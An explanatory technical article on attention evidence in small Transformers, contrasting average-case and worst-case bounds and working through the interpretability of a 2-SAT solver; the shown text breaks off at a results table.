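# Worst-case and average-case attention evidence for hypothesised algorithms in small Transformers

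## How attention works and what kinds of evidence it offers

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts a further symbol from it. Most of today's large language models are Transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. Its researchers often start with very small Transformers that they have trained on one narrow task, such as adding two numbers or finding the largest number in a list. They hope to produce a *hypothesised algorithm*, a human-readable procedure that they claim the network carries out internally.

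Much of the evidence for a claim like that concerns attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. Some researchers report an average over many inputs. Others prove a bound that holds for every input, or split the attention scores into a part due to the symbols and a part due to their positions. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, and seeing why requires some detail about how attention works.

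### The parts of a small Transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, each of them an item from a fixed vocabulary (a word fragment in a language model, a digit or a bracket in a toy task). The network has a learned vector for each token, the token embedding, and usually another for each place in the sequence, the positional embedding. It adds the two. The result is one vector per position, and these vectors are the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running total to which every later component adds its output. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one layer of a Transformer as two such additions:

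$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H_{\text{next}} = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H')$$

Here $H$ holds the residual stream vectors of all positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) multiplies a position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It treats each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector at a position into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit. The network predicts the item with the highest logit.

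*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies Transformers with only 8,320 learned numbers. They have a single layer, no MLP, a vocabulary of 64 integers, four positions and vectors of length 32.

### One attention head

An attention layer contains one or more *heads*, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head has four matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. Take a destination position $i$, the position that reads, and a source position $j$, the position that it reads from, with residual stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head first computes an attention score for the pair:

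$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_K x_j)\cdot(W_Q x_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then converts the scores of one destination into attention weights, and the weights determine what the head adds at that destination:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because, in the usual design for language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The weights for each destination are positive and sum to 1.

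The denominator includes the score of every visible source, so each weight depends on all the scores for that destination. If a source scores 6 and its only competitor scores 2, the source receives a weight of 0.98. With forty competitors that all score 2, it receives 0.58. Adding the same constant to every score for a destination changes none of the weights, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A score of 6 is therefore high or low only relative to the destination's other scores.

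Much of the vocabulary for discussing heads comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of Transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The query and key matrices enter the computation only as a product, the *QK circuit*, which determines the attention scores. The value and output matrices likewise enter only as the product $W_O W_V$, the core of the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. (They add in a footnote the caveat about the denominator: people speak of the attention pattern as a function of one source token and one destination token, but strictly it is a function of all the visible source tokens.)

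They also proposed a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all its attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen at the recorded values. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the second run's logits are a linear function of the tokens. The attention weights are therefore the only source of nonlinearity in such a model, which is one reason researchers study them so closely.

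The separation between the two circuits can cause errors in a model's predictions. In a one-layer model, the QK circuit relates the source token to the destination token, and the OV circuit relates the source token to the predicted token. Nothing in a single head relates all three at once, so a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their trained models.

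An attention weight on its own is partial evidence, because it gives the share of attention that a source receives, while the effect on the output also depends on the OV circuit. When no source matches, some heads place a large weight on a default token, often the first. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the output. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by scaling each weight by the length of the value vector at the source. Weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because earlier heads have written to $x_j$, which then holds more than the token at position $j$. The overview *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how far attention explains behaviour.

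### Average, every input, and the source of the score

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head, at a certain destination, reads from one particular source, which we call the relevant source. Let $a(x)$ be the attention weight that source receives on input $x$. In a leading example, the 2-SAT solver from *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), the destination is the second half of a logical clause and the relevant source is the first half. The researcher can then ask how the head behaves on average, how it must behave on every input, and which part of the attention score comes from the tokens and which from their positions.

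*Average-case evidence* is a statement under an input distribution $D$, such as one of these:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[a(x)] \ge m \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}[a(x) \ge \tau] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

A *worst-case bound* has a different quantifier and no distribution in it, only a set $X$ of inputs:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad a(x) \ge \tau$$

The average-case statements depend on how often each input comes up, so they can be true of one distribution and false of another, even when both draw on the same inputs. A single input in $X$ with a weight below $\tau$ makes the worst-case statement false, however rare that input is. The set $X$ is the *declared domain* of the claim, and the claim does not cover inputs outside it.

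A high average weight limits how common the exceptions can be. No weight can exceed 1, so if the mean weight is 0.95, at most a tenth of the inputs (by their probability under $D$) can have a weight below 0.5. With a mean of 0.55, the limit rises to nine tenths, which is almost useless. Neither mean identifies which inputs are the exceptions or shows whether they matter more than the rest.

Average-case standards are common for practical reasons. Palumbo and colleagues count a human-readable program as a valid interpretation of a network only if the two agree with high probability on inputs drawn from a distribution. They write that agreement on every input would be ideal but is much too strong a requirement in practice. They also require the program to agree with the network at each internal step, since it could reach the same answers by a different method.

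The question about tokens and positions is of another type, because it concerns how a score arises. In the first layer each vector is a token embedding plus a positional embedding, $x_j = e_j + p_j$. Multiplying out the score gives the *token-position decomposition*:

$$\sqrt{d}\, s_{ij} = e_j^\top M e_i + e_j^\top M p_i + p_j^\top M e_i + p_j^\top M p_i, \qquad M = W_K^\top W_Q$$

The four terms, with the source named first, are token-token, token-position, position-token and position-position. The position-position term is the same for every input, and the token-token term is the same wherever the two tokens appear. A hypothesised algorithm predicts which terms should distinguish the source a head reads from. These are the terms involving the source's position if the head's job is to read from the previous position, and the terms involving the source's token if its job is to find the largest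 number in a list. Only differences between sources matter, because anything a term adds equally to all of them cancels in the softmax.

The decomposition is exact for the first layer of a model without layer normalisation. In later layers, the vectors already contain information from other positions, so they no longer split cleanly into a token part and a position part. The decomposition also applies to scores rather than attention weights, so a source with a large token-token term can still receive a small weight if another source scores higher.

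### A worked example

Suppose a destination has two visible sources. The relevant source scores 6 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, while its competitor always scores 2. The relevant source's attention weight is $e^6/(e^6+e^2) \approx 0.98$ when it scores 6 and $e^0/(e^0+e^2) \approx 0.12$ when it scores 0.

A researcher can compress this into one number in at least three ways. One is to average the scores and then apply the softmax. The mean score is 3, which gives a weight of 0.73 against a competitor with a score of 2. Another is to average the weights, which gives 0.55. A third is to take the minimum weight, which is 0.12.

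No input produces the weight of 0.73, which describes a made-up input whose scores are all average. The number is useful because expected scores can be computed from the matrices without running the model. But a reader who saw only 0.73 could conclude that the relevant source gets most of the attention on a typical input, when on half of the inputs the competitor gets 88% of it. The head selects one source sharply on every input, and half the time it selects the competitor. From the mean of 0.55 alone, a reader could think that the head divides its attention about evenly, and might give up on the idea that it selects sharply. The minimum of 0.12 could suggest that the head mostly ignores the relevant source, when on half of the inputs it attends to almost nothing else. The minimum also doesn't measure how often low weights occur. If the low score occurred on one input in a thousand, the minimum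 would still be 0.12, while the mean weight would be 0.98.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.55 also can't be corrected as a fixed bias, because its direction can change. If the competitor scores 4 instead of 2, the softmax of the mean score drops to 0.27 and the mean weight to 0.45, so the softmax of the mean score is now the lower of the two. The softmax curves in different directions in different ranges, so averaging before it can give a higher or lower result than averaging after it.

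### Finding a bad input and proving that there is none

The example has only two kinds of input, so anyone can list them. Usually there are too many to list, and the researcher has to search. The two possible outcomes of a search provide very different amounts of evidence.

The claim that the relevant source always has a weight of at least 0.5 is false if the search finds an input where the weight is 0.12, and anyone can rerun that input to check. If the search finds no such input, the claim may still be false. For example, if the weight falls below 0.5 on one input in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand inputs will miss the failure 37% of the time. More generally, if $n$ random inputs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This is reasonable average-case evidence, but it doesn't bound how low the weight can be in the worst case.

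An adversarial attack, which adjusts the input step by step to make the result worse, finds rare failures much faster than random sampling does. But as Ladner and Althoff point out, an attack only shows that one bad input exists and cannot rule out a worse one. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to certify that the same sources keep the highest attention weights under every perturbation within a small range. They compare their certificates with the results of a search that combines random sampling and attacks. They treat the share of cases where this search finds no failure as an upper bound on the share that can be certified, and explicitly not as the true share of cases where the property holds.

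To show that no failure exists, a researcher has to cover the whole declared domain, either by checking every input or by a proof. Gross and colleagues could run all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences that their networks accept, though they found this practical only up to length four. A declared domain can also be small by choice. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a circuit verified over 1,280 prompts. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, by contrast, has around $10^{47}$ possible input sequences of length ten.

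A continuous domain, such as all small perturbations of an input vector, cannot be enumerated even in principle. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a simplified circuit can match the full model on any finite set of points but differ from it a small step away. They start from the standard verification problem, which is to determine whether any input that meets a given condition produces an output that fits a given description of unsafe outputs. The result counts as a guarantee only if it rules out such inputs across the whole region.

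For attention, the softmax formula makes one kind of proof fairly easy. Let $s_{\min}$ be the lowest score that the relevant source can have on any input in the domain, and $S_k$ the highest score that competitor $k$ can have. Then, on every input,

$$a(x) \;\ge\; \frac{e^{s_{\min}}}{e^{s_{\min}} + \sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

In the first layer, one can find these extremes from the token-position decomposition without sampling, because each position can hold only finitely many tokens and one can check them term by term.

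The bound may be pessimistic, because it combines the worst score of the relevant source with the best score of every competitor, and no actual input may do that. Suppose the competitor scores 2 when the relevant source scores 6, and −4 when the relevant source scores 0. The true weight is 0.98 on every input, but the formula still gives 0.12. So a low proved bound does not show that a failure exists, just as a search that finds no failure does not rule one out. The true minimum lies between the proved bound and the smallest weight that a search has found. Ladner and Althoff report their measurements this way, with a verified bound on one side of the true value and the result of an attack on the other. If the two are close together, the worst case is known. If they are far apart, either the search was weak or the bound is loose, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

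A proof can also concern the average case. Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on expected accuracy under uniformly random inputs. Their proof accounts for every possible sequence, so the result doesn't depend on a sample. But because the bound is on average accuracy, a network that satisfies it may still give the wrong answer on some sequences.

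## A 2-SAT solver: average attention and its token and position parts

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer to decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable, then examined one attention layer in several ways. Palumbo and colleagues published a later version of the work, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The case shows what we can learn about a head from its average attention, and how far splitting the scores into token and position parts can explain it.

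### The task and the network

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two literals. A literal is a variable, such as $x_0$, or its negation, $\neg x_0$. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. The task is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable (SAT), meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true, or unsatisfiable (UNSAT).

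The clauses $(x_0 \vee x_1)$, $(x_0 \vee \neg x_1)$, $(\neg x_0 \vee x_1)$ and $(\neg x_0 \vee \neg x_1)$ are together unsatisfiable, because each excludes one of the four possible assignments to the two variables. Removing any one clause makes the formula satisfiable. The right answer can therefore depend on a single clause, and a network that misreads one clause out of ten may get the whole formula wrong.

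The formulas in this study have ten clauses and five variables, which gives 32 possible assignments. The researchers generated them at random and balanced the dataset between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Each literal is one token, and so is each parenthesis. No token stands for "or", so every clause takes exactly four tokens. The first two clauses of a formula might look like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** | 7 |
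|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | $x_0$ | $\mathbf{\neg x_3}$ | ) | ( | $x_1$ | $\mathbf{x_2}$ | ) |

Positions are numbered from zero. The second literal of clause $i$, for $i$ from 0 to 9, is always at position $4i+2$ (2, 6, 10, ..., 38). The ten clauses take up 40 positions, and the network gives its answer at one final token, which makes the input 41 tokens long.

The network has two layers, which Palumbo and colleagues call blocks, each with attention followed by an MLP. It classifies 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

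### The parsing hypothesis

In the algorithm that Palumbo and colleagues hypothesise, the first block is a simple parser and the second block evaluates the clauses by approximate brute force, checking them against possible assignments. The attention evidence discussed here concerns the parser. According to the hypothesis, the parser turns a string of 41 tokens into a list of ten clauses and stores each clause in the residual stream at the position of its second literal.

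The second literal's position is a natural place to store a representation of the clause. Since no position can read from later ones, it is the first position in the clause where both literals are available. The token embedding already supplies the second literal there, so the head needs to fetch only the first, from one position back. The MLP can then combine the two into a representation of the clause.

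The hypothesis therefore predicts that at destination $4i+2$ the head should give substantial weight to source $4i+1$, and that the literals of earlier clauses should not draw much weight away from it. Not all of the weight has to go to $4i+1$. Weight on the destination itself adds no information from other positions, and weight on a parenthesis adds roughly the same vector in every formula, which later components can learn to discount. Weight on a literal from another clause is harmful because it mixes that literal into the stored clause.

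### One formula, then the mean over the test set

Palumbo and colleagues started with the attention pattern on a single formula. It suggested that the first block gathers each clause at its second-literal position, and that these are the positions that matter for the final classification. One pattern is enough to form a hypothesis, but there are $10^{20}$ ways to fill the twenty literal slots, and the pattern could differ on another formula.

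The mean attention weights over the test set repeat with period 4, the length of a clause. The first pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one formula. We would also expect this repetition from a head that carries out the same operation once per clause.

The pattern's period of 4 could come from the tokens or from their positions, though, because parentheses always occupy the same positions. A head that merely avoided parenthesis tokens would produce it, and so would a head that ignored tokens and had learned which positions to read from.

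Suppose the first two clauses are $(x_0 \vee x_1)$ and $(x_0 \vee x_2)$. At destination 6, positions 1 and 5 both hold $x_0$. If the scores depended only on the tokens, these two sources would receive equal weights, which would not distinguish the current clause from the previous one. To parse reliably, the head must therefore use the position of the source. Palumbo and colleagues say in their appendix that token-to-token attention cannot fully describe the parsing behaviour, which is why they divide the scores further.

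### Deriving the four parts

Let $t$ be a vector with a 1 in the slot for a given token and zeros elsewhere, and let $u$ be the same kind of vector for a position. Let the columns of $W_E$ be the token embeddings and those of $W_P$ the positional embeddings. The starting vector at a position is then $W_E t + W_P u$. Multiplying out the score as before, with $M = W_K^\top W_Q$ and without the division by $\sqrt d$, now gives the four terms as

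$$
\begin{aligned}
s ={}& t_{\text{src}}^\top (W_E^\top M W_E)\, t_{\text{dst}} && \text{(token-token)}\\
&+ t_{\text{src}}^\top (W_E^\top M W_P)\, u_{\text{dst}} && \text{(token-position)}\\
&+ u_{\text{src}}^\top (W_P^\top M W_E)\, t_{\text{dst}} && \text{(position-token)}\\
&+ u_{\text{src}}^\top (W_P^\top M W_P)\, u_{\text{dst}} && \text{(position-position)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The token-position term is wrong in the published appendix. It should end in the destination position, but it ends in the source token on one line and in the source position on the next. The first version would multiply the positional embeddings by a token, which makes no sense. The second would describe how much a token is preferred at its own position, whatever the destination. The error seems to be only in the notation, since the appendix interprets the four parts as the corrected formula requires.

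Each product in brackets is a lookup table, because the vectors on either side pick out one row and one column. For the ten second-literal destinations, the possible source tokens are ten literals and two parentheses, so the token-token table has $12 \times 10 = 120$ relevant entries, as does the token-position table. The position-token table has $39 \times 10 = 390$, and the position-position table has 210 once we exclude sources that come after the destination. These 840 numbers determine the first block's attention at every second literal in all $10^{20}$ formulas, so averaging is needed only to summarise their combined effect.

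### What the four parts contain

The main positional effect is in the position-position part, as the parsing hypothesis suggests. A head could also favour the current clause by scoring later sources higher regardless of the destination, because no destination can attend to positions after it. Such a head would need no position-position term that varied with the destination. The mean weights alone could not distinguish these two designs, but the decomposition can.

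The second main effect is a strong penalty on parentheses. Otherwise, the identity of the source token makes little difference, which helps a parser because it should fetch $x_3$ as readily as $\neg x_1$. Palumbo and colleagues find the penalty in the token-position part, except at destination 2. They also report a general preference against punctuation in a second panel. They label this panel token-position too, but judging by its place in the grid, it is probably the token-token part.

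The two effects partly work against each other. In the first several clauses, the position-position part gives higher scores to the positions where parentheses occur, especially opening parentheses. The token-position part lowers the scores of the parentheses that always occupy those positions, which leaves attention on each clause's first literal. The position-position table alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the head attends to each clause's opening parenthesis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the position-position part gives 3 to the opening parenthesis and 2 to the first literal, and the token-position part gives −4 to a parenthesis and 0 to a literal. The totals are −1 and 2, so with only these two sources, the first literal would receive a weight of 0.95.

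There may be no reason why the network learned a preference and a penalty that cancels it. On a well-formed formula, positions 0, 4, 8 and so on always hold an opening parenthesis. Adding any vector to the positional embeddings at those positions, and subtracting the same vector from the embedding of the opening parenthesis, would leave the sum unchanged. The network would then compute the same thing on every formula in the dataset, but the apparent preference and penalty could become ten times larger or disappear. Training on well-formed formulas constrains the sum, but how it divides between the two parts may be an accident of initialisation and of the path that training took.

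The division matters only for malformed strings. If a literal appeared where an opening parenthesis belongs, the positional preference would still apply but the penalty would not, so the head should attend to the misplaced literal. This prediction is testable, but Palumbo and colleagues don't propose their algorithm for such inputs.

A related ambiguity holds for all strings. Adding one fixed vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every positional embedding again changes nothing that the network computes, but it moves score differences among source tokens from the token-token part to the token-position part, or vice versa. The differences in the sum of the two parts stay fixed, so the claim that the head disfavours parentheses as tokens is more robust than the claim that this penalty depends on the destination's position rather than its token.

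### The exception for $x_0$

The simple description fails in the first clause, mostly when the second literal of that clause is $x_0$ or $\neg x_0$. In those cases, the usual pattern of token preferences, with its strong penalty on parentheses, does not hold. Preferences for the source position are fairly consistent across destination literals, except when the destination is $x_0$ or $\neg x_0$. Palumbo and colleagues call the first-clause exception "somewhat odd" and suggest that destination 2 behaves differently because everything to its left belongs to the first clause, so the network gains less from learning a specific pattern.

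This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. At position 2 the visible sources are the opening parenthesis, the first literal and position 2 itself, so the head cannot attend to a literal from another clause. But it could still put nearly all its weight on the parenthesis and lose the first literal. The explanation also applies equally to all ten literals that can occupy position 2, so it doesn't explain why $x_0$ and its negation stand out.

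The exception usually doesn't make the network's answer wrong. The network is wrong on 0.24% of test formulas. If all ten literals are equally common at position 2, a fifth of the formulas have $x_0$ or $\neg x_0$ there, so even if every error fell in that fifth, the error rate within it would be only 1.2%. The head may still read enough of the first literal for the MLP to recover it. Or the network may answer most of these formulas correctly without a fully accurate first clause, since a single literal often doesn't decide the answer. The accuracy figure is compatible with both explanations, and the second would be a small failure of the parsing hypothesis.

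### Expected scores under random literals

To show how the four parts work together on typical formulas, Palumbo and colleagues calculated the expected scores for uniformly distributed literals. They call this a distributional attention analysis. It requires only the lookup tables and can be done without running the network.

Fix a destination $p = 4i+2$ that holds literal $t$, and write $s(t', q)$ for the score of source token $t'$ at position $q$. Each source position falls into one of a few cases:

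$$
\bar s(q) =
\begin{cases}
s(\text{“(”},\, q) & q \equiv 0 \pmod 4\\
s(\text{“)”},\, q) & q \equiv 3 \pmod 4\\
\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{\ell} s(\ell, q) & q \equiv 1, 2 \pmod 4,\ q < p\\
s(t, p) & q = p
\end{cases}
$$

The tokens at parenthesis positions are known, so nothing needs averaging there. At an earlier literal position, the average runs over the ten literals $\ell$. When the destination attends to itself, the source token is the same literal $t$, not an independent draw.

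The calculation takes little compute because a score is linear in the source's embedding, so the average of the ten literals' scores equals the score of one made-up token whose embedding is the average of theirs. If we put this token in every earlier literal slot, we can replace a sum over a very large number of formulas with one pass through the tables.

The same shortcut limits what the result can show. For a fixed destination, the token parts contribute the same average to every earlier literal position, so any difference between those positions in $\bar s$ comes only from the two parts that involve the source's position. This isolates the positional preference quite well. But if one literal had such a high token score that it drew attention away from the current clause whenever it appeared earlier in the formula, averaging would spread its effect evenly over all the literal positions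 and leave their ranking unchanged.

Palumbo and colleagues then applied the softmax to the expected scores. The result is not the expected attention weight, for the reason that made 0.73 and 0.55 differ in the earlier example. It does have an exact meaning, however. The logarithm of an attention weight is

$$\log a_q = s_q - \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

and the last term is the same for every source of a given destination. Taking expectations on both sides and normalising gives

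$$\mathrm{softmax}(\bar s)_q = \frac{G_q}{\sum_k G_k}, \qquad G_q = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log a_q]\big)$$

$G_q$ is the geometric mean of the weights that source $q$ receives. The softmax of the expected scores therefore consists of these geometric means, rescaled to sum to 1. Occasional values near zero lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary mean. If a source receives weights of 0.9 and 0.001 on two equally likely formulas, its ordinary mean is 0.45 and its geometric mean is 0.03. After rescaling, a source's weight can still be above or below its ordinary mean, because the rescaling also depends on the geometric means of the competing sources.

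### Two averages over two sets of formulas

The mean weights from the test set and the softmax of the expected scores both support the reading that the head mostly fetches the first literal of the current clause. But they are different kinds of average, taken over different distributions. The expected scores assume that each literal is equally likely. The test set consists of random formulas that the researchers balanced so that half are satisfiable.

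Balancing should affect mean weights more than expected scores. If the generator treats all variables and both signs alike, balancing leaves all literals equally common, because renaming variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, never changes whether a formula is satisfiable. But balancing can change which literals occur together. An expected score involves only two tokens, and their joint distribution affects only the token-token part, where the preferences among literals seem to be weak. The expected scores should therefore be nearly the same under both distributions. A mean weight is more sensitive to the difference because it depends, through the softmax denominator, on every literal up to the destination.

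An average over the whole dataset can also combine two populations with different statistics, since satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas may differ in other ways even when there are equal numbers of each. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), a study of the harder 3-SAT problem, uses a stricter design. Its "marginal" datasets contain pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ in a single literal. The formulas have between 4.1 and 4.4 clauses per variable, close to the ratio of about 4.26 at which random 3-SAT formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. With such pairs, a difference in mean attention between the two classes could hardly come from the frequencies of variables or clauses. For the 2-SAT solver, separate means for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas would be an easy partial substitute.

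A larger gap in the evidence is that averages can hide failures on particular literals. Suppose that, against a single competitor, the first literal of a clause leads by 3 points for nine of the ten literals and trails by 3 for the tenth. Whenever the tenth literal comes first in a clause, it receives a weight of only 0.05. With ten clauses and independent, uniformly random literals, 65% of formulas contain at least one such clause. The mean lead is still 2.4, so the softmax of the expected scores gives 0.92, and the mean weight is 0.86. Both look like good support for the parsing hypothesis.

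Nothing suggests that this solver fails so severely. Its accuracy of 99.76% would be surprising if it regularly lost a literal in most formulas. But that argument relies on the network's answers, and the attention averages would look much the same whether or not it did. One can find the missing information by searching the lookup tables for the literals that give the relevant source its lowest score and its competitors their highest, then putting these scores into the softmax bound given earlier.

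## A 2-SAT solver: replacing components with the hypothesised steps

Attention evidence, whether an average or a bound, is about where the first block reads from. It doesn't show that the block stores each clause in a form the second block can use, or that the second block then checks assignments. To test the whole hypothesised algorithm, Palumbo and colleagues compared it with the network one step at a time. They also replaced components of the network with steps of the algorithm and counted how often the answer changed. We call this second method a *replacement test*.

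### Translating between vectors and clauses

After the first block, the network's state is 41 vectors of real numbers, while the program's state is a list of ten clauses. Comparing them requires a translation in each direction. An *abstraction map*, written $\alpha$, takes a network state and returns the program state it supposedly represents. A *concretisation map*, written $\gamma$, takes a program state and builds vectors that the network can process.

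Both terms come from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs through simplified descriptions of their values. For example, an analyst who tracks only signs knows that the product of two negative numbers is positive without knowing either number. In this example, $\alpha$ maps −7 to "negative", and $\gamma$ maps "negative" to the set of all negative numbers. In a replacement test, $\gamma$ has to return a single state rather than a set, because a network can only run on actual vectors.

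Abstraction discards information because many different sets of vectors can represent the same ten clauses. Applying $\alpha$ and then $\gamma$ therefore usually doesn't return the original vectors. According to the hypothesis, the rest of the network doesn't use the lost information.

### The four axioms

Suppose the network runs its components one after another, and the program has one step $h_i$ for each component. On input $x$, let $z_i$ be the network's state after component $i$, and let $\hat z_i$ be the program's state after step $i$ when the program runs on its own from the start. Let $R_i(z)$ be the answer the components after component $i$ give when started from state $z$, and let $y$ be the network's normal answer. Each axiom may fail with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from a distribution $D$.

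*Prefix equivalence* compares the two states after every step up to $i$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\alpha_i(z_i) = \hat z_i\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

In plain terms, the program should arrive at the state that the abstraction map finds in the network.

*Component equivalence* tests one step at a time, by giving it the network's own previous state in translation:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\alpha_i(z_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

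A step can pass this test even if earlier steps of the program are wrong, because it doesn't receive their output.

*Prefix replaceability* puts the program in place of the first $i$ components, translates its state into vectors, and lets the rest of the network finish:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[R_i(\gamma_i(\hat z_i)) = y\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

*Component replaceability* does the same for a single component, and the network computes everything before and after it:

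$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1})))) = y\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

All four are average-case statements. The equivalence axioms compare internal states, while the replaceability axioms compare only final answers.

Equivalence alone would be too easy to satisfy, because the 41 vectors after the first block still determine the whole formula. A complicated enough $\alpha$ could work out satisfiability by itself, and that work would be wrongly attributed to the network. Replaceability makes this harder, because the rest of the network must be able to use the vectors that $\gamma$ builds. But replaceability alone isn't enough, because it checks only the answers. Palumbo and colleagues also apply the axioms to an earlier analysis of a network that does modular addition.

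### The first block

Nothing comes before the first block, so for this block the prefix and component versions of each axiom are the same. That leaves one test of equivalence and one of replaceability.

In the equivalence test, the abstraction map recovered the same ten clauses from the network's state as the program read from the tokens, for every formula tested. The error is 0.849 if the two literals of each clause must also be in the same order.

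The high error of 0.849 does little harm to the hypothesis, because $(x_0 \vee x_1)$ and $(x_1 \vee x_0)$ mean the same thing and a 2-SAT solver doesn't need the order of the literals. The network does seem to retain some information about the order, though. The axiom compares complete lists, so a single reversed clause among the ten makes the formula a mismatch, and pure guessing would give an error of about 0.999. If mistakes were independent and equally common in all ten clauses, the observed error would mean that the map reversed about one clause in six.

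The replacement test gave a less clean result. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the first block with the program's parser, the network's answer changed on up to 4.18% of formulas. The unmodified network is wrong on 0.24% of test formulas, so nearly all of these changes turn right answers into wrong ones. The modified network's accuracy is about 96%.

This may seem to conflict with the evidence that the first block mostly fetches the first literal of the current clause. But the attention averages and the replacement test concern different things, and the replacement changes the network's state in two ways that the averages don't cover:

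- The vectors that $\gamma$ builds for a clause ignore attention to earlier clauses. The softmax never makes that attention exactly zero, so the network's real vectors can contain small traces of other clauses.
- The readout token, the final token where the network gives its answer, also has a vector after the first block. The parser has no account of what this vector contains, so $\gamma$ replaces it with its mean. Any information about the particular formula that the first block has already collected there is lost.

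A small change to a vector can change the answer on a formula near the network's decision boundary. That explanation would leave the parsing hypothesis roughly correct. Alternatively, the readout vector could hold a substantial shortcut unrelated to parsing, in which case the hypothesis would omit part of the algorithm.

Palumbo and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Two more runs would largely separate them, one replacing only the clause vectors and one replacing only the readout vector. If replacing only the readout vector accounted for most of the 4.18%, the attention averages would be a good guide to the parser's quality after all.

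### What zero failures can establish

Each error rate that Palumbo and colleagues report is an upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, and not the rate that they observed. They calculate it with the Clopper-Pearson method. If $k$ of $n$ random formulas fail, the upper limit $u$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^{j}(1-u)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate is $u$. If the true rate were above $u$, this probability would be less than 5%. The method uses the exact binomial distribution, so it works even when failures are very rare or absent, where the usual bell-curve approximation is inaccurate.

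With no failures, only the $j=0$ term remains, so $(1-u)^n = 0.05$. For the 80,000 formulas in the clause-content test,

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/80{,}000} \approx 0.0000374$$

which is the precise version of the $3/n$ rule mentioned earlier. For common failures, the limit is close to the observed rate. With 80,000 formulas, an upper limit of 0.0418 corresponds to an observed rate of about 0.0406.

An upper limit of 0.0000374 on the failure rate is very good average-case evidence, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. It allows about one failure in every 27,000 formulas. If all $10^{20}$ ways to fill the literal slots were equally likely, nearly four thousand trillion formulas could fail within that limit.

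The standard calculation behind the 95% also assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. If the researcher instead keeps drawing formulas until the number looks good, the limit can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation for causal claims about networks, which gives a statistical guarantee that holds no matter when the researcher stops.

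### The second block: 34 neurons

Palumbo and colleagues say that the second block's attention patterns obscure the algorithm. This makes sense because the readout token needs information from all ten clauses to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, so heavy attention to one clause and light attention to another doesn't reveal what test the network applies to them. The main computation happens in 34 neurons of the MLP's hidden layer.

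According to the hypothesis, these neurons respond to assignments that satisfy the formula. A single neuron can do this in principle. The clause $(x_0 \vee \neg x_3)$, for example, is false under the 8 of the 32 assignments that make $x_0$ false and $x_3$ true. If every clause that a given assignment violates lowers the neuron's input enough to turn it off, the neuron stays on only when the assignment satisfies the formula. The network can then answer SAT if any of the neurons is on.

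The real neurons are messier than this, and Palumbo and colleagues tried two ways of describing them. One describes each neuron with a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula. The other uses a *disjunction*, a list of assignments where the neuron should be on if any of them satisfies the formula. A disjunction is easier to read but less flexible, since it can't express a condition such as "this assignment satisfies the formula and that one doesn't".

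| Test | Decision trees | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence error | 0.182 | 0.309 |
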